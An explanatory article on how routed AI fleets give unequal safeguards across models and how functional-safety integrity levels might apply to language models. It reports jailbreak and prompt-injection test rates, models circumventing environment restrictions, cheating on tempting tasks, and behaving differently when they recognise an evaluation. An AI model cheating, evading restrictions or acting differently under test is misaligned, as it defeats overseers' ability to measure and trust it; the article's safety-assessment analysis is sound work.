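# Allocating safety requirements across a fleet of routed AI models

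## What is a routed fleet of AI models, and how unequal are its safeguards?

Many AI services that look like one assistant actually run several models. A service's *fleet* is the set of models it can send a request to, and its *router* is the component that decides which one answers. Operators build services this way mostly to save money and respond faster. A model that reasons for minutes before answering is expensive to run, and the wait doesn't help someone who wants a recipe converted to grams.

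The models in a fleet also differ in how well they resist misuse. A *safeguard* is anything that prevents harmful output or action. Some safeguards are inside a model, such as training that teaches it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, including account monitoring, rules about who may use which model, and *classifiers*, which are separate and usually smaller models that check requests or answers and can block or redirect them. The router, safeguards and model that a request passes through make up its *path*. Two people who type the same words into the same product can be on different paths, and one person can change paths between messages without noticing.

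### Five ways a request reaches a model

When routing by difficulty or cost, the router estimates how demanding a request is before any model answers it, then picks a model to match. The estimate may come from a small trained model or a few hand-written rules.

In a *cascade*, the routing decision comes after the first answer. The cheapest model answers every request, a check scores the answer, and a low score sends the request to a stronger model. If the check measures only quality, a fluent harmful answer from the cheapest model goes straight to the user. A check that scores refusals as poor answers will also send refused requests to a second model, which may comply.

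A *fallback* sends a request to a different model after an event such as a safety flag, a usage limit or an outage. When a classifier flags a request as risky, the service may pass it to another model, as Anthropic does in some of its products. If the user has reached a usage limit or the first model is down, a spare takes over. The operator has usually chosen this spare because it is cheap or available, but the requests it receives may be just as dangerous as those the first model received.

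Someone outside the service can also choose the model. Many products let users pick from a menu, and developers who use a provider's programming interface (API) name the model they want. Some developers go through a third-party gateway, which offers models from many companies through one interface and can switch among them by price or availability. A fleet of that kind may have no classifier that covers every model.

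### ChatGPT from August 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a system of several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the launch, the system's router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as "think hard about this" in a prompt. OpenAI continued to train the router on when people switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and how often answers proved correct. These signals all concern quality. OpenAI did not list any safety signals, though it may have used some.

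The fast model was gpt-5-main and the reasoning model was gpt-5-thinking. Each had a mini version, which took over once a user reached a usage limit. Developers could skip the router and directly call gpt-5-thinking, its mini version or a still smaller "nano" version.

The router changed which models people used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on Go, its cheapest subscription; Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) traces the change to a release note of 11 December. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model of its series, unless they picked a reasoning model by hand. OpenAI said they preferred the standard chat.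 The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, adds that the slow models had hurt the number of daily users and cost a lot to run.

Removing the router also removed a safeguard, because by then the router had been forwarding conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI defended the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default, now scored better on safety benchmarks. OpenAI had therefore replaced a safeguard in the router with one in the model. The replacement may have been adequate, but a better score than before doesn't establish that. It would take a comparison of the new default with the specialised models on conversations with people in distress.

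Paid users kept automatic switching. From March 2026, they could turn it on or off in a settings menu, according to a notice reposted in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). By the middle of the year, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described GPT-5.5 Instant, the default for all logged-in users, as an auto-switching system that could move a complex task to the reasoning model. ChatGPT did not always show a trace of the reasoning when it switched, so users could not always tell which model had answered.

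The limits were more visible. Plus and Go users could send 160 messages in three hours, after which a mini model answered until the limit reset. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company had made GPT-5.3 Instant Mini the fallback model in April and had left it out of the model menu because it was only a fallback. An outside tester would have had to use up an allowance to examine it in ChatGPT.

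In August 2026 OpenAI simplified the arrangement. Its GPT-5.6 family has three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper middle model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers received Sol for both quick answers and long reasoning, while free users received Luna with unlimited text chats. A new "Think" button gives Luna more time. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points out that the button does not switch users to a stronger model, though OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default.

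GPT-6 followed on 7 October. 鲍 reported in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that paying users would get GPT-6 Sol, and free and Go users GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from later that month, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for free and Go users, so the rollout may have been incomplete or the page out of date. According to the same page, subscribers get GPT-6 Sol at four levels of thinking, and only the top level, Pro, uses a different model, the larger GPT-6 Astra.

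By late 2026, the router of 2025 did much less of the model selection in ChatGPT. Which model handles a request depends mostly on the user's plan and choice, and otherwise on usage limits. The fleet has not shrunk, because the older models stayed in the menu when GPT-6 arrived. Limits can also move a request to an older generation. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6.

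### How far apart the models are

The clearest early measurement comes from the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI took requests that its models should refuse, wrapped them in known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and had an automatic grader judge whether the output was safe. On prompts about non-violent crime, the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, gave unsafe output 0.5% of the time, while the fast model, gpt-5-main, did so 6.6% of the time, about thirteen times as often. On prompts about violence, the rates were 0.1% and 5.2%. Users of the same product could get either model, and a router chose between them based on how hard the question was.

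These results are historical, since OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. The test was also narrow, because it used only known jailbreaks and didn't adapt them to the model under attack. The rates don't directly measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Even in 2025, the smaller model sometimes did better on safety tests. On prompts from biosafety-relevant PhD holders working as red teamers (testers who attack a system to find its flaws), gpt-5-thinking failed 7.9% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 6.4%. The mini model also did slightly better on a sample of dangerous biology prompts that resembled real traffic.

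A year later, the comparison is even more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated 6 August, reports tests of Sol and Luna on hard conversations modelled on real use, at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment and with the surrounding safeguards off. Sol did better on non-violent crime, with 0.3% failures against Luna's 1.0%. The two were nearly level on violent crime and self-harm. Luna did much better on gore, sexual content and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI tested each model for statistically significant differences from the previous production model but did not test Sol against Luna, so the small gaps deserve little weight, though the ten-point gap on gore is harder to dismiss.

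October's card on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is the most recent to compare a large and a small ChatGPT model. In the figures 鲍 reported from it, Sol was better at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Sol also adhered better to the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a user's message may not override the operator's. Luna was better at respecting limits on its own actions. At maximum reasoning effort, it got around restrictions in its environment in 15.9% of cases, compared with 28% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without system-level controls and warned that the models sometimes recognise a test, which makes the results harder to apply to real use.

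| Test | Larger or slower model: failures | Smaller or faster model: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime (August 2025) | gpt-5-thinking: 0.5% | gpt-5-main: 6.6% |
| Jailbreaks, violence (August 2025) | gpt-5-thinking: 0.1% | gpt-5-main: 5.2% |
| Biology, red-team prompts (August 2025) | gpt-5-thinking: 7.9% | gpt-5-thinking-mini: 6.4% |
| Hard conversations, non-violent crime (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.3% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 1.0% |
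| Hard conversations, sexual content (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 2.6% |
| Hard conversations, gore (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 23.5% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 13.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection (October 2026) | GPT-6 Sol: 2.9% | GPT-6 Luna: 4.2% |
| Instruction hierarchy (October 2026) | GPT-6 Sol: 0.01% | GPT-6 Luna: 0.21% |
| Getting around restrictions (October 2026) | GPT-6 Sol: 28% | GPT-6 Luna: 15.9% |

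The rows come from different tests, so they don't show a trend over time. The gap on non-violent crime was six points in 2025 and less than one in 2026, but the 2025 test used jailbreaks and the 2026 test used difficult conversations. No single ranking of the models by safety fits the table, because which model is weak depends on the *hazard*, meaning the kind of harm in question.

### Where the differences come from

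Size explains less than one might expect, given how often Luna wins, and training seems to matter more. OpenAI trained both gpt-5-thinking and its mini version to reason before answering, which it says helps models follow safety policies. The two scored similarly on biology. The fast gpt-5-main, which OpenAI doesn't class as a reasoning model, did much worse than gpt-5-thinking on jailbreaks. The biology and jailbreak results come from different tests, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

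A model's age affects its safety because developers keep improving their methods while attackers can reuse old prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection at 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about eighteen. A Pro subscriber whose allowance runs out makes roughly the reverse move, from Astra back to GPT-5.6, though the version of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT was tuned separately and may score differently. Since August, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" has covered two models, one in Chat and an earlier release in OpenAI's coding and work products, so a safety figure for Sol could refer to either.

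All the figures in the table describe models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and those safeguards also vary. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so it added extra layers of protection. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower monitor judged whether their content was dangerous. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours attacking gpt-5-thinking through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three. A path can therefore block dangerous output that its model alone would allow, provided the monitor is on that path. As a further safeguard specific to Astra, OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use in outside deployments for signs that it is acting against its instructions.

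The user's status also changes the path. OpenAI planned a less restricted gpt-5-thinking for vetted life scientists. It would answer detailed questions on dual-use biology but still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as high-risk, and it applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. When a gateway brings in several providers, each has its own policy on what to refuse and decides for itself which checks are worth paying for.

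Some of this inequality is deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as "adapted to each model's capability profile". This makes sense because a model that can break into well-protected computer systems needs a monitor that may be wasted on one that can't. Equal safeguards everywhere would be simple to specify but expensive to run, and the router could still misroute a request. An operator who accepts unequal safeguards, however, needs to know how much inequality the service can tolerate, and for which hazards. Engineers of cars and chemical plants handle a similar problem with integrity levels, which grade how much confidence a part's safety function requires. The operator of a fleet of AI models likewise has to decide what each model, each classifier and the router must guarantee for the whole to be safe enough.

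## How does functional safety set requirements for the parts of a system?

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protective equipment working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, which applies to systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants and automatic train stops. Carmakers use an adaptation of it, ISO 26262. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 applies until a new one is published. Voting on the new edition ended on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

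Functional safety starts with the whole product and works down to its parts, because engineers can't say how reliable a car's sensor must be until they know what its failure would do to the car. They list the product's hazards, rate each one, and write a safety goal for it with an integrity level. Then they design the architecture and allocate requirements, each with its own integrity level, to the parts.

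### From a hazard to a safety goal

In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues analysed a generic electric power steering system for the US Department of Transportation. In such a system, a motor adds torque to the driver's own, while the steering column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. They worked out how each function of the system could go wrong. One function is to sense the driver's torque on the steering wheel, and a sensor that measured it in the opposite direction could make the motor steer the car where the driver didn't want to go. In a separate analysis, they started from the controller's commands and looked for circumstances in which each would be unsafe.

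Together, the two analyses identified four hazards for power steering. The car might move sideways when it shouldn't, or not move sideways enough. The power assistance might suddenly cut out. This version also steered the rear wheels, so a wrong rear-wheel angle might create drag and make the car less responsive. Steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link in normal operation, had six hazards, including complete loss of steering control. All of these hazards describe what happens to the car without specifying which part caused it.

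ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, light and moderate injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm.

The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces the table of all 36 combinations. The level depends only on the sum of the three digits, with 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Half of the combinations have lower sums and get no ASIL, and for these the company's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

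JTEKT, a maker of steering systems, rates power steering at the top of all three scales. An unwanted swerve can kill (S3), every trip involves steering (E4), and a driver has very little time to counter the motor (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so the level is ASIL D. If drivers could normally correct the swerve, controllability would be C2 and the level would drop to ASIL C. In Lohn's examples, failed brake lights get ASIL B and losing the rear lights on both sides gets ASIL A. Lohn also expects some systems to need a higher level in more automated cars, because human drivers will be less able to correct their faults.

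The safety goal restates the hazard as a requirement. Here, the car must not steer without a command, and the goal is rated ASIL D. Most products have several goals at different levels. The battery pack described in *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) must not catch fire (ASIL D), overcharge (C) or discharge too far (B). Calling it "an ASIL D battery" would leave out the levels of the other two goals. A single grade for each model in ChatGPT's fleet would also hide differences between hazards, because GPT-5.6 Luna did better than Sol on some hazards and worse on others.

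### Levels with numbers attached

Under IEC 61508, engineers instead estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without a protective function and decide how often they could tolerate it. The function must reduce that frequency to the tolerable level, and the size of the required reduction determines its Safety Integrity Level (SIL). Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives one set of SIL bands for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

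| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | one in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | one in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | one in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | one in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose a reactor reaches a dangerous pressure once in ten years, and its operator will accept a burst vessel once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system can then be allowed to fail on one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which falls within SIL 2. If a separate relief valve handles nine out of ten pressure rises, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail on one demand in 50, and SIL 1 is enough. The operator can count the valve only if it is independent of the shutdown system, meaning that no single cause could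 disable both.

Aviation has five levels, with A the strictest, the reverse of the ASIL order. In DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Level B covers hazardous effects, C major effects, D minor effects and E no effect. Lohn's rough conversion puts level A at one failure in a billion hours, B at one in 10 million, C at one in 100,000 and D at one in 1,000. On the same scale, ASIL D and SIL 4 are both around one in 100 million. Lohn concedes that reading the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice, and for software that reading does not work at all.

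### Failures without a rate

As hardware wears out, valves stick and chips fail under heat or vibration. A manufacturer that has tracked thousands of these parts can say how often they fail. These are random hardware failures, and engineers can combine their rates to check a design against the bands in the table.

Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or operation. Rausand explains that such a failure follows deterministically from its cause, and that only a change to the design, the process or the documentation removes it. A software bug is the usual example. The program doesn't wear out, but it fails whenever the triggering conditions recur, and a copy on a second computer fails along with it. How often users see the failure depends on how often they meet those conditions, so a failure rate measured on the test bench may be a poor guide to the rate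 for different users. According to DO-178C, as quoted by Lohn, "the likelihood that software contains an error cannot be quantified" in the way that random hardware failures can. Nearly all failures in a language model are systematic, because its weaknesses come from how its developer trained it.

The standards mainly require more rigour at higher safety levels, where developers must use more demanding methods, document more, and submit to more checking. ISO 26262 has long tables showing how strongly each method is recommended at each ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a 2017 paper on machine learning in cars, gives the example of error handling in software. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, which means keeping a reduced service going after a fault. At ASIL D, developers also need independent parallel redundancy. The people who check the work must also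 be more independent of the development team as the level rises, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association.

The two standards differ in how much they rely on failure rates. The Volpe Center, a US government research centre for transport, considers it a strength of ISO 26262 that a hazard's level doesn't depend on any failure rate. ISO 26262 separately sets numerical targets for hardware. IEC 61508 builds failure rates into its levels, but it also caps the level according to how much redundancy the hardware has and what share of its failures are either safe or detected. If that share is below 60%, a complex subsystem with no redundancy cannot qualify for any SIL, however low its calculated failure rate.

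A software level therefore indicates how much effort people put into avoiding and finding errors. The standards don't give a measured relationship between that effort and the number of errors that remain, though it seems reasonable to expect fewer errors with more effort. ZVEI accepts that software developed to an ASIL may still contain errors.

### Which parts inherit the level

Once the goals and levels are settled, engineers design the architecture and break the goals down into requirements for its parts. For example, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) starts with five safety goals and ends with 81 functional safety requirements, spread across the control module, the sensors, the steering actuators, the power supply, the communication links and several other parts.

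Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the first edition of Part 9 of ISO 26262, each safety requirement inherits the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the safety goal it is derived from. Each part of the system takes the highest ASIL among the requirements it implements.

In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) work through a controller that switches on an electric motor when several sensors give the right combination of readings. Switching it on at the wrong moment would violate an ASIL D goal. A false reading from any one sensor could cause that, so every sensor inherits ASIL D, as does the software that combines the readings. On a first pass, the motor and the circuit that drives it also get D. But the motor is brushless and turns only when it receives three precisely timed signals, which a broken circuit could not produce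 by accident. The circuit and the motor therefore cannot violate the goal by themselves, so both drop to QM. They would have stayed at D if the motor didn't need such signals.

In this example the switch-on is dangerous only above a certain speed, so Favaro and Piovesan add a speed sensor and a check that blocks the motor above that speed. This makes the car safer, but it doesn't lower the level of any part. To lower a part's level, the engineers would have to show that the check and the main software are independent, and then follow the rules for decomposition, which replaces one demanding requirement with two redundant, less demanding ones.

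The useful test is whether a part's failure could violate the safety goal on its own. In a fleet, this is true of any model whose answers reach users unchecked. A mini model that takes over at a usage limit can help with a cyberattack as directly as the flagship if it is capable enough, but a model that only writes titles for saved chats probably can't.

### When unequal parts share an element

A part with a mild safety requirement, or none, can still make a part with a strict one fail if the two share a resource such as memory. For example, a car's control unit, a small computer, may run both braking software and a trip counter. If the trip counter overwrites the braking software's memory, the brakes may fail, no matter how carefully the braking team worked.

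Part 9 of ISO 26262 includes a clause on "criteria for coexistence of elements", which the current edition, BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), retains. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), this means that all software on one control unit must meet the highest ASIL present unless the designers put the components in separate partitions and ensure that these do not interfere with one another. Similarly, IEC 61508 applies the highest SIL among a safety system's functions to the entire system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. ZVEI compares software of mixed integrity to a chain because, without further measures, the whole has no more integrity than its lowest-integrity element.

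Holding every component to the strictest safety level in the system can be expensive. TASKING (2021), a vendor of automotive software tools, describes a control unit with 150 software components, of which 14 are safety-relevant at ASIL B. The other 136 would have to meet ASIL B too, unless they were shown not to interfere with those 14.

The rule applies when parts with different levels share an element and a failure in the lower-level part could spread to the higher-level one and violate a safety requirement. In the clause that exida, a functional safety consultancy, quotes from Part 9, interference always runs from a part with a lower level, or none, to a part with a higher one. Engineers who want to keep the lower level must provide evidence that such failures cannot spread, or that the system will detect them and limit their effects in time.

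ISO 26262 names three routes by which software can interfere:

- **Memory.** In the Linux kernel, for example, a low-level driver may corrupt data that other components rely on, as ELISA (2021), a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux, points out. A memory protection unit, which is a piece of hardware, can block one partition from writing to another's memory.
- **Timing.** One task may hog the processor and delay the rest. A watchdog can check that each task runs in order and on time.
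- **Communication.** Software that passes a message along may alter it. End-to-end protection lets the receiver detect that.

ZVEI adds that the mechanism keeping the parts separate must meet the highest safety level on the control unit, because the argument for leaving the other software at a lower level depends on that mechanism.

Freedom from interference is a weaker condition than independence. It rules out failures that spread from one part to another, but not a single cause, such as a power cut, that makes both fail at once. exida distinguishes the two because decomposition requires full independence and coexistence doesn't.

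The coexistence rule is also much narrower than the idea that a system is only as safe as its weakest part. Once the trip counter is isolated, it can crash without making the brakes any less safe. But isolation cannot lower the level required of a part that can cause the hazard itself. A weak model that gives a user dangerous instructions violates the safety goal directly, without interfering with another model, so its level comes from inheritance. Interference in a fleet would include a weak model leaving text in a shared conversation that misleads a stronger one, or using so much computing time that a monitor misses its deadline.

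Designers who can't show freedom from interference, or don't want to, can build everything to the highest level. ZVEI calls this "Maximum ASIL Design" and considers it typical where a large share of the software is safety-related anyway. It avoids the complexity and runtime overhead of partitions, but it takes more development effort, and any remaining errors can spread freely because nothing separates the parts. This approach is also hard to combine with "black-box" software from outside suppliers, because the carmaker often doesn't know how the supplier developed it and can't influence the process. An operator that rents its models from several AI companies has the same problem with most of its fleet.

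## Can a language model be given an integrity level?

An operator that rents models from several AI companies can't inspect how each company trained them, but it can still decide how much it needs to rely on each model. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) defends this way of setting integrity levels. One author worked for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the other for TÜV Rheinland, a certification company.

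### A level belongs to a function

Engineers determine a control system's integrity level by asking what it controls, what happens if it gives a wrong command, and what else could prevent the harm. The answers don't depend on how the system works internally, so Braband and Schäbe conclude that an AI system can get its level by the same methods as any other. Only the rules for checking whether it meets that level may have to change.

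In their examples, a nursing robot that gives patients medicine surely needs a safety integrity level (SIL). A speech recogniser may not need one, depending on how the product uses the words and whether there is a safe backup. Likewise, a language model needs no SIL for converting recipes but a demanding one for answering people in crisis.

This part of the argument is hard to fault, but someone still has to decide what the system being assessed includes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. If the function is to withhold help with biological weapons, the system has to include the safeguards, so the two products need separate assessments.

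For the assessment itself, Braband and Schäbe treat a trained system as a statistical model whose mistakes use up part of the failure budget. SIL 1 allows a rarely used function to fail on at most one demand in ten. They give half of that 0.1 to the hardware and half to the AI. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" on the basis of a single number, and its budget is

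α + 2γ = 0.05, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

Here α is the chance of a dangerous mistake, calculated from the least favourable plausible values for the average and spread of the data. γ covers the risk that the true average or spread lies outside its plausible range, which can happen because the system learned from a limited sample.

Braband and Schäbe's calculation works because it assumes that the data follow two bell curves. Nobody can write down an equivalent distribution for everything people might type into ChatGPT. Braband and Schäbe admit that even their simple example needed complicated mathematics, and they want assessors to analyse more flexible models in depth. Without that analysis, they see only two options. The AI can do a job in which its mistakes have no critical consequences, or a simpler conventional system with the required SIL can check every dangerous decision and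 block the bad ones.

A simple check can be enough for a model that takes actions on a computer. For example, a fixed permission rule will stop the model from deleting a customer database, whatever its reasoning. But a simple rule can't determine whether a chemistry answer will help a student or a poisoner, so that check is usually another trained model, which needs its own assessment.

An operator can therefore demand a level from a language model. It is much harder to find out whether the model meets it.

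### How much can testing prove?

The obvious way to measure a model's failure rate is to send it many requests and count the failures. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. SIL 4 requires a rate below one in 10,000 for a rarely used function, and showing this takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000.

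For functions in continuous use, the bound is measured in hours. Braband and Schäbe give the required failure-free operation as 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure matches the strict end of its band, while the SIL 4 figure matches the lenient end. A single machine would need about 34,000 years to reach 300 million hours.

Two 1993 papers are the classic statements of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't show in any practical amount of time that software meets the failure rates required in aviation. Running several versions of the program in parallel doesn't solve this, since engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which takes as much testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood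 and Strigini offered the rule of thumb that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a year without failing should give it about an even chance of running another year without failing.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a computer can send 30,000 prompts quickly and cheaply. Finding the right prompts is harder. Only a dangerous request tests a safeguard against dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, then 30,000 requests from ordinary use include about 30 dangerous ones, and 30 clean results only support a failure rate below 10%. The tester needs 30,000 dangerous requests that resemble what real users send. Rewording a few hundred known prompts won't supply them, because the variants aren't independent.

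The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. Each new version of the model needs a new set of trials, because training can introduce failures that the old version didn't have. ChatGPT's subscribers got a new main model in August 2026 and another in October.

Lohn found in 2020 that even the best image classifiers failed more than once in 100 uses, which meets SIL 1 at best. Some results for language models are now better. Taken at face value, GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3% failure rate on non-violent crime falls within SIL 2, while its 23.5% on gore is too high for any level. OpenAI picked hard conversations for that test, so failure rates in ordinary use are presumably lower, but the test doesn't show by how much. Testing can plausibly support the lower levels for hazards that arise in ordinary use, if the sample is good.

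### When an attacker chooses the input

The 3/n bound assumes that requests are random draws from some population, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will reword the request until something works. If a model fails on one attempt in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a script can make that many overnight. Because the failure is systematic, a prompt that works once will probably work again, including for anyone the attacker shares it with.

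Industrial security uses a different kind of level for such cases. IEC 62443, a family of standards on protecting industrial control systems from cyberattack, has four security levels, each defined by the attacker the system must withstand rather than by a failure rate. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks that use simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialist knowledge of control systems, and level 4 covers attacks with extensive resources and high motivation.

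Testers of language models already collect evidence that would suit such a scale. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. OpenAI's 2025 biology exercise with gpt-5-thinking can be read the same way, since without the monitor the biologists got one practically useful answer per 127 hours of work.

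The effort needed to make a model fail is an unstable measure, because it drops as soon as someone publishes a working jailbreak or automates the search for one. A result of "several hours" therefore needs a date and a description of the attackers and their tools. Effort is still a better measure for misuse than a failure rate. A failure rate is better suited to a hazard such as bad advice to a person in crisis, where few users are trying to make the model fail. The same model may therefore need one kind of integrity level for crisis advice and another for cyberattacks.

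### What replaces development rigour?

For conventional software, an integrity level mostly reflects how carefully people developed and checked it. Reviewers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but no line of code in a language model makes it refuse to help with a poison. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, explains that data, rather than instructions, essentially determine how a learned component behaves. It lists seven challenges for certification, including specifying what the component should do and showing that the training data represent real use. To keep the problem manageable, the paper considers only systems that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. It also leaves out cybersecurity,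 which an assessment of a public chatbot would have to cover.

Requirements for a language model are also hard to define precisely. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) points out that most conventional processes assume developers can define the requirements completely and precisely before the system goes into operation. "Don't help with cyberattacks" isn't precise in that sense, since the same explanation of a software flaw can help an attacker or the person who has to fix it. The paper also describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case while developers train a component, but AMLAS too is meant for learning from labelled examples.

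For the most capable models, agreement on good practice was still some way off in late 2026. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI said it wanted to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It added that progress in AI had outpaced several risk management practices.

An alternative is to treat the model less like software and more like a pilot. Regulators license pilots on the basis of exams, supervised hours and continued fitness for duty, without examining how their brains work. In 2020, Lohn considered this approach promising but not a near-term solution, because the procedures were designed for humans. Human operators also differ from one another, so they are unlikely to share the same blind spot, but testing each of them in depth would be too expensive. A developer can test one copy of a model very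 thoroughly, but any blind spot the tests miss will be in every copy.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are weaker evidence for an integrity level if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

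Some recent models seem to act on a suspicion that they are being tested, though a model can have the suspicion without acting on it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative".

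Anthropic's own audit supports this. Using tools that read a model's internal states, the company found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

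The 3/n bound weakens as the gap between a model's failure rates in use and in tests grows. If a model fails five times as often in use as in tests, which is roughly the ratio in peralice's experiment, n trials without a failure only show that its failure rate in use is below 15/n. Showing a rate below 0.0001 would then take 150,000 clean trials, and the tester would have to know the ratio.

But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results a lot, in one direction when the stated aim was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since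 the added line revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour.

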